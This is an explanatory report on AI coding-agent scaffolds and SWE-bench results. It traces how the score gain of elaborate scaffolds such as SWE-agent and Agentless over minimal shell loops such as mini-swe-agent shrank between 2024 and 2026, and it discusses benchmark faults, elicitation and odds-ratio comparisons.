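# The shrinking advantage of elaborate agent scaffolds over minimal ones

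## What a scaffold does and how its contribution is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and reading the results. A language model alone only produces text. The software that turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back is the agent's scaffold (many sources say "harness"). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a pair consisting of a model and the software around it. Anthropic likewise distinguishes Claude, the model, from Claude Code, the software that supplies file access, a shell, memory and the loop in which the model acts and reads results.

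A good or bad test score can come from either of these two parts of an agent. In 2024 researchers could raise a model's score on programming tasks by half or more by changing only the scaffold. Developers have since trained models to work as agents, and many of these models do about as well in a plain loop with a shell as in an elaborate scaffold. One such loop, mini-swe-agent, has a core of about a hundred lines of code. How far the advantage of elaborate scaffolds has shrunk, and why, matters to anyone who judges from a test what a model can do.

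### The agent loop and its parts

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, as a sample task. A user reports that calling the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` causes a crash, because the code uses the variable `kern` before assigning it a value. An agent might handle the report as follows. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the report and some instructions. The model replies with a shell command that searches the code for the definition of `kernS`. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then prints the function, finds the path on which `kern` never gets a value, edits it, and runs the user's example again. If the example still crashes, the scaffold adds the error message to the conversation and the model tries again. Once the example works, the model issues a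 submit command, and the scaffold collects the edits as a patch. The full record of actions and outputs is called the run's trajectory.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop the form that most later agents share. At step *t* the model receives an observation *o_t* and chooses an action *a_t* based on the context *c_t* = (*o_1*, *a_1*, …, *o_{t−1}*, *a_{t−1}*, *o_t*), which is everything that has happened so far. They added the option of writing a "thought", which changes nothing in the environment but joins the context and so can influence later steps. Their question-answering agent had three commands, which let it search Wikipedia, look up a string in a page, and finish with an answer. The loop did not prevent reasoning errors, which made up 47% of a sample of failed runs that they labelled by hand. This category includes getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and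 actions.

Even a loop this small has six parts that a designer can vary. The prompt states the task and the rules. The tools are the actions the model can take, which may be a shell alone or a set of special commands for searching, viewing and editing. The feedback format is how results appear to the model. For example, many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so the scaffold in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) inserts a sentence reporting the success.

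Context handling determines how much of the run's history the model receives at each step. The simplest approach keeps everything, but each call then resends the whole history, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Yang and colleagues shortened all but the last five observations to a single line each. When the conversation nears the model's input limit, Anthropic's scaffold summarises the older part (context compaction), which can lose instructions from early in the run.

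Control flow determines whether the model or the program picks the next step, and the stopping rule determines when the run ends. According to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a mini-swe-agent run ends when a command's output begins with a completion marker or when the agent reaches a cost or step limit. If a reply is badly formatted, the error text is added to the conversation and the loop continues. Anthropic's loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, so a model that pauses halfway to write a progress note without a tool request ends its run. Guo and colleagues divide the scaffold slightly differently and include two more responsibilities: a store for plans, logs and checkpoints, and a layer that checks and restricts what the agent does.

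### From a bare loop to a product

ReAct is at the minimal end of the range. The research institute Epoch AI uses a similarly minimal loop for its own tests. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a simple prompt, a shell, a file editor, a tool for applying patches, and a reminder after each turn of how many tokens remain. In this report, a minimal scaffold is a plain loop with a shell, or a shell and an editor, and little else.

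A fixed pipeline is harder to classify as minimal or elaborate. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents its pipeline as the simple alternative to agents, and it is simple in that the model never decides what to do next. The program first shows the model a tree of the repository's files and has it pick out those that look suspicious. It adds files found by a separate search, then has the model narrow these down to classes and functions, and then to the exact places to edit. The model writes several candidate patches and several tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the program runs the tests, ranks the patches and submits the best. The pipeline belongs with the elaborate scaffolds because all these steps build a good deal of knowledge about debugging into the software.

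Claude Code is more elaborate still. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists file, search, shell and web tools, subagents that work in a separate context and return a summary, automatic compaction, memory that persists between sessions, and reminders that the software automatically adds to the conversation. It also lists snapshots for undoing edits and several permission modes, which protect the user's files. That protection doesn't raise the score on a benchmark run in a throwaway container, so a product's scaffold can be worth having even where it adds nothing to a score.

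### SWE-bench and what counts as a pass

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from one family of tests. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the 2,294 accepted requests that resolved a reported issue, changed the test files, and made at least one failing test pass. Each became a task in which the agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the code has 438,000 lines, and the human solution changes about 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, resolved 1.96% of the tasks without any loop. A search program picked some files, and the model wrote a patch in one go.

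An automatic grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests check that the patch fixes the reported problem; for the SymPy bug, the test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests check that the patch has not broken anything else. A task counts as passed only if every test in both sets succeeds, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it passes.

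Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so the SWE-bench maintainers made a 300-task subset called Lite. They removed tasks whose issues had images, outside links or fewer than 40 words, and tasks whose fixes touched more than one file or more than three separate places, then sampled from the rest. The Lite tasks are mostly small, self-contained bug fixes.

The Verified subset of 500 tasks is instead meant to exclude tasks that no one could fairly pass. For example, one task in the full set had a test that required the exact wording of a warning the issue never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, three per task, and discarded a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks.

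SWE-bench Verified still contains faulty tasks. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix or the wording of the issue for some tasks, which means those tasks were in the models' training data. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) groups with the newer benchmarks of longer and harder tasks.

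A model will tend to fail a task in any scaffold if the task's tests reject correct patches, and will probably pass in any scaffold if it remembers the fix. Both kinds of task pull the measured difference between scaffolds towards zero. A small difference on Verified in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that the scaffolds perform similarly than the same difference on tasks the model has never seen.

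### The scaffold gap

Write S(*m*, *s*) for the percentage of tasks that model *m* passes in scaffold *s*. The scaffold gap is then

G(*m*) = S(*m*, elaborate) − S(*m*, minimal),

in percentage points, with the same model and the same tasks on both sides. Yang and colleagues supply an early value. On the 300 Lite tasks GPT-4 Turbo passed 18.00% in their SWE-agent scaffold and 11.00% with only a shell, so G was 7 points, a relative gain of 64%. Yet their summary gives the advantage as 10.7 points. The larger figure comes from a shell-only agent whose prompt lacked a worked demonstration, and which passed 7.33%. Neither number is wrong. G belongs to a pair of scaffolds as much as to a model, and it means little until one knows what the "minimal" side contained.

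G is also a net figure. On a shared set of *N* tasks, it equals 100 × (*b* − *c*)/*N*, where *b* is the number of tasks the model passes only in the elaborate scaffold and *c* is the number it passes only in the minimal one. If *N* is 500, *b* is 40 and *c* is 35, G is 1 point, even though 75 tasks had different outcomes. The scaffold may not have caused all 75 differences, because some outcomes also change when the same setup is rerun.

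A change of scaffold often brings other changes with it, most commonly a larger token budget. A scaffold that plans, retries and hands work to subagents uses more tokens, and a minimal loop might have done just as well with the same number. This probably explains little of the difference in the SWE-agent comparison, where a solved task cost an average of $1.67 with the elaborate scaffold and $1.46 with the shell. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly, but the rise alone doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

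A faulty connection between scaffold and benchmark can make either the scaffold or the model look weak. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, some because they lack network access and others because of mismatched software versions. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect. The SWE-bench maintainers warn that results from versions 1.x and 2.x of their minimal agent are not necessarily comparable, because 1.x extracts commands from the model's text and 2.x uses the model's tool-calling interface. A scaffold that cannot parse a model's replies can score near zero even if the model is capable.

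The model may also differ between the scaffolds being compared. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several releases, so two leaderboard entries under that name may have used different ones. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using a single dated release throughout. Settings can differ too. Claude Code chooses the model's reasoning effort when the user has not set a level, so in a comparison with a plain loop, the same model may reason longer in one scaffold than in the other.

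### Training, elicitation and headroom

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a model by having it act over many steps in an environment and rewarding the outcome. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation of one such training system, describes one episode. The model works on a repository inside mini-swe-agent, inspecting, editing and testing until it submits a patch or runs out of turns or time. The system applies the patch, runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and stores the trajectory with the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward sequences of actions more likely. This reinforces habits that lead to passing patches, so no one needs to write down how to search a codebase or recover from a failed edit. Guo and colleagues expect planning, tool use and recovery to move partly into the model in this way, while the scaffold still provides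 access to the environment, stored state and safety limits.

Elicitation is the work a tester does to make a model show what it can do, such as writing a better prompt, supplying better tools or allowing more tokens. Elicitation headroom is the difference between what the model scored and what it could score with better elicitation. No one can observe it directly. Finding a better set-up shows that the headroom was at least as large as the improvement, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the headroom is small. This is a problem for safety testing because a low score may reflect a poor set-up instead of a weak model. OpenAI, which used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models could act autonomously to a dangerous degree, pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% in an early retrieval-based scaffold to 28.3% in the best one. A tester with only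 the first figure would have thought the model nearly useless at the task until someone else built the better scaffold.

Two claims about what has happened since then need separate evidence. The first is that G has shrunk for models trained as agents, which anyone can check by running the same model in both kinds of scaffold. The second is that the improvement a tester could once get by building a better scaffold now comes from training the model.

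G can shrink even if the headroom hasn't moved to training. Faulty or memorised tasks may be reducing the difference between scores, or the elaborate scaffold may suit the model badly, in which case a better one would still help. The remaining headroom might also lie in something neither scaffold varied, such as a much larger token budget. Measuring G for the same model before and after agentic reinforcement learning, with the scaffolds and tasks held fixed, would help test the claim about training.

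## 2024: special interfaces that raised the scores of chat models

In early 2024, builders of programming agents had to work with chat models, which were trained mainly to answer in conversation and handled a Linux shell badly. Yang and colleagues asked how much a better interface could make up for this without changing the model. Human programmers rarely work in a bare terminal when they can have an editor with search and error marking. The researchers argued that a language model likewise needs an interface suited to its own weaknesses. They built SWE-agent to give OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo such an interface.

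### SWE-agent, command by command

SWE-agent adds a small set of commands to the shell. Yang and colleagues read runs on development tasks to see where the model got stuck and changed the commands accordingly. They then chose settings, such as the viewer's window size, by trying different combinations.

In the SymPy example, the agent has to find the faulty `kernS` function. In a plain shell, the model tended to search directories with long chains of `cd`, `ls` and `cat`, or to run `grep` and get back many irrelevant lines. SWE-agent offers `find_file`, which searches file names, and `search_file` and `search_dir`, which search the text of one file or of a whole directory. Each returns a summary of at most 50 results. If a query has more matches, the tool returns none of them, only a suggestion to write a more specific query.

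Once the agent has found the file, `open` shows at most 100 lines of it, with line numbers, the file's full path and a count of the lines above and below. Further commands scroll the window or jump to a line. The shell's `cat` would print the whole file. Unlike a person, who can skim, a model has to process every line, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse.

Editing was the hardest part. In a shell, the model could either rewrite an entire file to change a few lines or use `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method shows the edited file. SWE-agent's `edit` command replaces a specified range of lines with new text, and the viewer then displays the result.

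SWE-agent runs a syntax checker on each edit before it takes effect. If the checker finds a serious error, such as wrong indentation, SWE-agent discards the edit, shows the model the error with the code before and after, and prompts it to try again. This addressed a common failure in which the model broke the syntax and then edited the same few lines over and over. Even with the checker, at least one edit failed in 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

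SWE-agent's last component shortens the growing history by replacing older observations with one-line summaries. This removes file contents that later edits have made outdated and leaves room for more steps. The model's thoughts and commands stay in full, so it still has a record of what it planned and did.

### What each part was worth

With a worked demonstration in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo passed 33 of the 300 Lite tasks (11.00%) with only a shell and 54 (18.00%) in SWE-agent, a difference of 7 points. Without the demonstration, it passed 7.33% with only a shell and 16.3% in SWE-agent, a difference of 9 points. Yang and colleagues give a larger advantage of 10.7 points in their introduction, but that figure includes some of the demonstration's effect because it compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell-only agent without one.

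Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Lite tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |
| `edit` without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Search that steps through matches one by one | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
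| No demonstration | 16.3% |

The `edit` command mattered most. Without it, SWE-agent passed 31 tasks, two fewer than the shell-only agent, even though it still had its search commands and file viewer. Most of SWE-agent's advantage over the shell seems to have depended on a workable way to change a few lines of code.

The model passed 11 fewer tasks with the search tool that steps through matches than with no search commands at all. The tool copies the search function of editors such as Vim and VSCode, where the user presses a key to see the next match. Human programmers stop when they find what they want, but the model tended to call `next` until it had looked at every match, which could use up its budget of $4 per task or fill its context window. A more elaborate scaffold can therefore lower the score.

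One percentage point on Lite is only three tasks, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. When Yang and colleagues ran the same set-up six times, the average score varied little, but the outcome on individual tasks could change considerably. The agent solved 23 fewer tasks without `edit`, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. It solved seven fewer without the search commands and five fewer without the demonstration, and differences that small might not recur in another run.

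Many runs still failed with the better commands. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the unsuccessful Lite runs by cause, after finding that its labels matched their own 87% of the time on a sample. About half (52.0%) ended in a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which is more a failure of programming than of tool use. Another 23.4% came from a series of failed edits, which the interface was supposed to prevent. With the same commands, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed 13.00% of the Lite tasks, but there is no shell-only result for Opus, so its scaffold gap is unknown.

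### Agentless takes the decisions away

Xia and colleagues saw similar weaknesses but drew a different conclusion. Models used tools imprecisely, chose poor next steps when free to choose, and seldom noticed misleading results, so an early mistake could spoil the rest of a run of 30 or 40 turns. Xia and colleagues designed Agentless, a pipeline with fixed stages, to prevent this.

Once the pipeline has narrowed the search to classes and functions in three files, it prompts the model four times for the exact places to edit, because a single answer might miss the right one. For each answer, the model receives the code at those places, with ten lines on either side, and writes ten patches, which gives 40 candidates per bug. Each patch consists of a passage to find and its replacement, so the model never has to rewrite a whole file.

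The validation step selects one of the 40 patches. The model first writes 40 versions of a test that should reproduce the reported bug. The program runs them on the unrepaired code and keeps the most common version among those that reproduce it. It then runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It prefers those that also pass the new test. Finally, it submits the patch that occurs most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

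The generated tests were unreliable. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 Lite tasks, but the human developers' own fix passed only 94 of these tests. The pipeline reduces the effect of bad tests by checking the existing tests first, and by ignoring the generated test when no patch passes it.

With GPT-4o, Agentless passed 32.00% of the Lite tasks, compared with 18.33% for SWE-agent. Although it generated 40 candidate patches per task, it used only about 78,000 tokens per task, compared with SWE-agent's 498,000, and cost $0.70 rather than $2.53. It was also better at finding the bug. In 69.7% of tasks, its patch covered the files that the human fix had changed, compared with 58.3% for SWE-agent.

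The difference on SWE-bench Verified is similar. Guo and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent (116 of 500 tasks) and 38.8% in Agentless (194 tasks). They caution that these results come from separate submissions, which may differ in model release or number of retries. Agentless was also changing. In August 2024, OpenAI ran GPT-4o once in Agentless with default or documented settings and got 33.2%. The 38.8% is for version 1.5, which *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) dates to late October in its list of leaderboard entries. Agentless therefore led SWE-agent by 10 to 16 points, depending on which Agentless result one uses.

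### Low and high elicitation

By the end of 2024, the gap between a quick test and the best public result had become large enough to matter for forecasts. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict agent performance a year ahead in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and called the results "low elicitation". The October 2024 release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold. Their "high elicitation" figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2%.

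Pimpale and colleagues took the 62.2% figure from the public leaderboard, where it was the best known result using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CodeStory's coding product, Aide, produced it. The MIT AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent systems, lists Aide's method as parallel exploration of single trajectories with a reward rubric, which apparently means that Aide made several separate attempts at a task and used the rubric to judge them. CodeMonkeys, a system that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built to use more computation on each task, reached 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the lab applied its selection method to patches from several of the top leaderboard systems, the score rose to 66.2%, higher than any of those systems had scored alone.

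*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites scores of 33% and 62.2% for one model on one benchmark, a gap of roughly 30 points. The gap accurately measures what the simple test missed, but it overstates what better tools and prompts can do, because the higher score includes the benefit of several attempts. Pimpale and colleagues also handicapped the lower score by stopping every run after 50 messages.

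Their simple runs also allow a rough comparison with SWE-agent on newer models. The June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.9% of Verified in their loop. *Satori-SWE* (2025), in a comparison of published results, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.6% in SWE-agent, a score also from June 2024. GPT-4o passed 20.6% in their loop and 23.2% in SWE-agent, though the two runs may have used different releases of the model. SWE-agent scored about 3 to 7 points higher than a loop that already had a file editor.

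For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high, so they expected the difference to last. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%, and thought the difference was smaller because people had put far less work into scaffolds for it. In their low forecast for SWE-bench Verified, they did not anticipate that mini-swe-agent would come close to the best scores in 2025.

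### Anthropic's two tools

A sign that elaborate scaffolds were losing their advantage came in October 2024, when Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 49% on SWE-bench Verified, up from a previous best of 45%. The scaffold had a prompt, a shell tool and an edit tool. Anthropic built it on SWE-agent's code but aimed to leave as much control as possible to the model. The prompt suggested an approach without imposing fixed stages, and the run continued until the model ended it or exceeded its context limit of 200,000 tokens.

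Anthropic still put a lot of work into the two tools. It tested how models might misunderstand the tool descriptions and rewrote them to prevent those mistakes. Models sometimes got relative file paths wrong after changing directory, so the edit tool accepts only absolute paths. The model supplies the old text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again. The two tools therefore include a simpler version of the part of SWE-agent that had mattered most in 2024, reliable editing with immediate feedback, but not its special search commands.

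Anthropic also found that the new Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions where they had repeated the same mistake. Many of its successful runs took hundreds of turns. In SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo's successful runs took a median of 12 steps and its failed runs averaged 21, and Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much. A model that can recover from its own errors benefits more from a long run and depends less on software that prevents those errors.

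Run length may also explain much of the difference between the two simple scaffolds. The October Sonnet scored 33% in Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold and 49% in Anthropic's, although both were plain loops with a shell and an editor. A limit of 50 messages would cut off any run that needed hundreds of turns. Anthropic's more careful tool descriptions probably helped too, and no one has separated the two effects. A better plain loop could recover about 16 of the 29 points between "low" and "high" elicitation.

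Elaborate scaffolds were still ahead at the end of 2024. Guo and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.8% in Agentless and 53.0% in OpenHands, an agent platform that adds web browsing and a Python environment. Their highest entry for the model is 53.6%, in PatchPilot, a structured repair pipeline. These systems scored 2 to 5 points more than Anthropic's loop with two tools, and Aide, with its parallel attempts, scored 13 points more. Agentless beat Anthropic's loop by less than 2 points, whereas it had beaten SWE-agent by at least 10 when both used GPT-4o.

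## 2025: a hundred-line agent comes close to the best scores

In July 2025, the Princeton and Stanford researchers behind SWE-agent released mini-swe-agent, which drops nearly everything they had built the year before. Kilian Lieret (2025), one of its developers, explained on the forum Hacker News that much of the code in 2024 agents worked around models' recurring mistakes, such as rerunning a failed command unchanged or treating a command with no output as if it had never run. By 2025, companies were training models specifically to work as programming agents, so the team wanted to know how simple an agent could be and still score near the top.

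### The loop

This is the entire control flow of version 1:

```
history = [system prompt, task prompt]
loop:
    if the step limit or cost limit is reached: stop
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    commands = shell code blocks in reply
    if there is not exactly one command:
        add an error message to history; continue
    output = run the command in a new subprocess
    if the command timed out:
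        add a timeout message to history; continue
    if the first line of output is the completion marker:
        return the remaining lines as the patch
    add output to history
```

The model submits its work with an ordinary shell command that prints the completion marker and then the code changes, so the scaffold needs no separate submission tool.

The model's only tool is the shell. To fix the `kernS` bug, it has to find the function with `grep`, print it with `sed` and change it with `sed` or a short script. The model has no `edit` command, the part of SWE-agent that had helped GPT-4 Turbo most.

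The agent also has no persistent shell. Each command starts in a fresh process, so a `cd` in one step has no effect on the next, and the model has to write `cd some/directory && ...` each time it runs a command in another directory. This avoids a long-running session that can hang or end up in a strange state. *Mini SWE Agent*, the project's description on the package index PyPI, recommends this design for its stability and because a tester can move the agent into a container by replacing one function call.

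Finally, mini-swe-agent has no context compaction. It appends each step to the history and never removes or shortens earlier ones, so the saved trajectory is exactly what the model received. This makes failures easier to diagnose and the trajectories easier to use as training data.

### What the prompt still contributes

The hundred lines do not include the prompt. The configuration for SWE-bench, printed in a post on GPT-5's results (SWE-bench, 2025), is longer than the agent's code. It recommends reading the relevant files, writing a script that reproduces the issue, editing the source, running the script again, and testing edge cases. It forbids changes to the tests and warns against interactive editors such as `vi`. It also gives sample commands for creating a file, replacing text, and printing a numbered range of lines. The model can use the last of these to view part of a file, which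 SWE-agent did with a built-in file viewer.

The configuration also controls what the model sees after each command. If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the model receives only the first 5,000 and the last 5,000, with advice to use a narrower search or print fewer lines. Every observation starts with the command's return code, so the model can tell whether a command succeeded even if it printed nothing. In 2024, SWE-agent had needed a special message for that. The 65% score that made mini-swe-agent known therefore reflects both the loop and the prompt, which includes a fair amount of advice on how to fix a bug.

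### The bash-only leaderboard and version 2

The main SWE-bench leaderboard ranks whole systems, from simple loops to systems that make many attempts and review them. At the end of July 2025, the team added a leaderboard that runs every model in mini-swe-agent with the same configuration. According to SWE-bench's *Bash Only* page, this returned to the benchmark's original purpose of mainly evaluating language models. The maintainers fix general faults and clarify the prompt, but do not tune the set-up to raise scores.

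Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 led the first list with 65%, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 50% and 60%. In August, GPT-5 also reached 65%, and GPT-5-mini reached 60% and cost $18 to run on all 500 tasks.

The change from text parsing in version 1 to tool calls in version 2 can affect scores. Text parsing works with any model that can write text, but a reply with two code blocks or none wastes a step. A tool call puts the command in a structured field separate from the model's prose. This may raise scores for models with extensive training in tool calls and lower them for models that handle tool calls badly. Version 1 also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero for models that supported this, while version 2 leaves it unset. The leaderboard therefore shows the version number beside each result.

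### 65% compared with what?

Lieret compared the 65% with the roughly 70% that most more elaborate agents scored with Sonnet 4, and wrote that the team was "pretty stunned". They had spent more than a year developing SWE-agent and had not expected such a small system to come so close. The 70% was a fair summary of the competing agents' scores. In the same month, *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* (Netsch, 2025) reported that the company Bloop's agent, also using Sonnet 4, had taken fifth place on the main leaderboard with 71.14%.

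The step limit probably did not lower mini-swe-agent's scores. The agent could take up to 250 steps and spend up to $3 per task, and according to SWE-bench, most models needed fewer than 50 steps for the tasks they solved. Sonnet 4 took longer, but its score levelled off at around 100 steps.

Anthropic's own score for Sonnet 4, 72.7%, came from a scaffold that is minimal in the sense used in this report. Guo and colleagues call it a "vendor scaffold" in their survey, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, it had only a shell and an edit tool, like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had removed the planning tool it gave the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenHands, a much richer system, scored lower with Sonnet 4, at 70.4%.

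The scaffold gap for Sonnet 4 therefore depends heavily on which minimal scaffold is used for comparison. OpenHands scored 5.5 points higher than mini-swe-agent and 2.3 points lower than Anthropic's loop. Most of the difference between 65% and the best single-attempt scores seems to come from something other than elaborate scaffolding, possibly a reliable edit tool or Anthropic's prompt and settings.

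Making several attempts per task still helped. Anthropic also ran Sonnet 4 many times in parallel, discarded patches that broke the repository's visible tests, and had a scoring model choose among the rest. This used much more computation but raised the score to 80.2%, 15.3 points above mini-swe-agent. The hundred-line agent therefore came close to the best scores only among systems that submit their first attempt.

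### Minimal and developer-reported scores

The table compares each model's score in mini-swe-agent with the main score its developer reported. It leaves out Anthropic's higher results from parallel attempts. Many of the pairs appear in the survey by Guo and colleagues. For the other models, most mini-swe-agent scores come from the *SWE-bench Verified* page of the testing company Vals AI (2026). The developers' later scores come from Anthropic and from two public lists, kept by the company Steel and the directory There's An AI For That. The rows are roughly in order of release.

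| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | Developer's score (%) | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.7 | 10.9 | 1.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 7.8 | 1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 77.2 | 7.2 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 76.2 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 4.1 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8 | 80.0 | 7.2 | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 2.6 | 1.17 |
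| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 6.0 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4 | 79.6 | 2.2 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 80.6 | 1.8 | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0 | 87.6 | 5.6 | 1.55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 4.0 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 68.8 | 80.4 | 11.6 | 1.86 |

The difference has usually become smaller, but not steadily. It was 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the median for the eleven models after Sonnet 4 is 4.1. Among those later models, it was only 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro, but 5.6 for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the difference for Qwen 3.7 Max in May was the largest in the table.

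### Points and odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of how a scaffold's effect changes as models improve. A model that passes 50% of tasks in a minimal scaffold can gain up to 50 points from a better scaffold, but a model that already passes 95% can gain at most five.

Odds ratios partly correct for this. The odds of passing are the passes divided by the failures. In mini-swe-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds were 52.8/47.2, or 1.12, and in Anthropic's scaffold they were 63.7/36.3, or 1.75. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.57. In general, for a minimal score *p* and a higher score *q*,

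odds ratio = [*q*/(100 − *q*)] / [*p*/(100 − *p*)],

and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

For the three models whose scores suggested a steady decline, the odds ratios are 1.57, 1.44 and 1.11, so the difference also shrinks on this scale. If Gemini 3 Pro had gained as much in odds as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, its score would have risen from 74.2% to 81.9%, a difference of 7.7 points. The higher starting score therefore explains about 3 of the 9 points by which the difference fell. The other 6 reflect a smaller gain in odds, though the scaffold's own effect did not necessarily weaken.

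How two differences compare sometimes depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or odds. In the 2024 shell-only comparison on Lite, GPT-4 Turbo went from 11% to 18%, a difference of 7 points and an odds ratio of 1.78. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's difference was larger in points but smaller in odds, though the tasks also differed. Opus 4.7's difference is about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in points, but their odds ratios are almost the same, 1.55 and 1.57.

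Points are the right scale for a tester who wants to know how many more tasks a model would have passed in the other set-up. The odds ratio is better suited to checking whether a change of set-up helps newer models less than it helped older ones. Using it assumes that a set-up of constant strength multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, which is convenient but has no particular theory behind it. The ratio also becomes unstable when scores are near 100%. On 500 tasks, two extra passes give an odds ratio of 1.02 for a model that had passed 250, but 1.16 for one that had passed 485.

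Faulty tasks also distort the odds. If no model could pass the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, the real maximum would be 418 tasks, and the odds ratios would be 1.87 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.92 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.30 for Gemini 3 Pro. The decline between the first two would disappear, but the larger drop to Gemini 3 Pro would remain. This is an extreme case, because models do pass some of the faulty tasks.

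### What else differs between the columns

Guo and colleagues attribute the developers' advantage of 2 to 4 points, for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, to scaffold-level decisions such as prompt design, selection among candidate patches and extra computation. Candidate selection cannot explain Anthropic's main scores, because Anthropic reports its results with selection separately. The prompt and the amount of reasoning are more likely causes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* says the company allowed the model 200,000 tokens for thinking and added an instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write tests first. Anyone could add that instruction to mini-swe-agent's prompt without making the agent more elaborate.

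Reasoning effort alone can change a score by as much as some of the differences in the table. In mini-swe-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% with medium effort and 76.8% with extended thinking. The number of runs can also differ. Anthropic's 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 is an average over ten trials, while a leaderboard entry may be a single run.

Developers have also used different sets of tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 63.7% would be between 62.3% and 64.5% on the full set, depending on how many of the 11 missing tasks it passed, so the missing tasks explain little of its 10.9-point gap.

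Two testers using mini-swe-agent can get different results for the same model. For Gemini 3 Pro, the SWE-bench team measured 74.2%, 2 points below the 76.2% that Google reported, while Vals AI measured 76.4%. For GPT-5, the two testers got 65.0% and 69.0%. A difference of 2 points is 10 tasks, and small changes can produce it. When the SWE-bench team had mini-swe-agent choose at random between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 at every step, it scored 67.2%, about 2 points higher than with either model alone.

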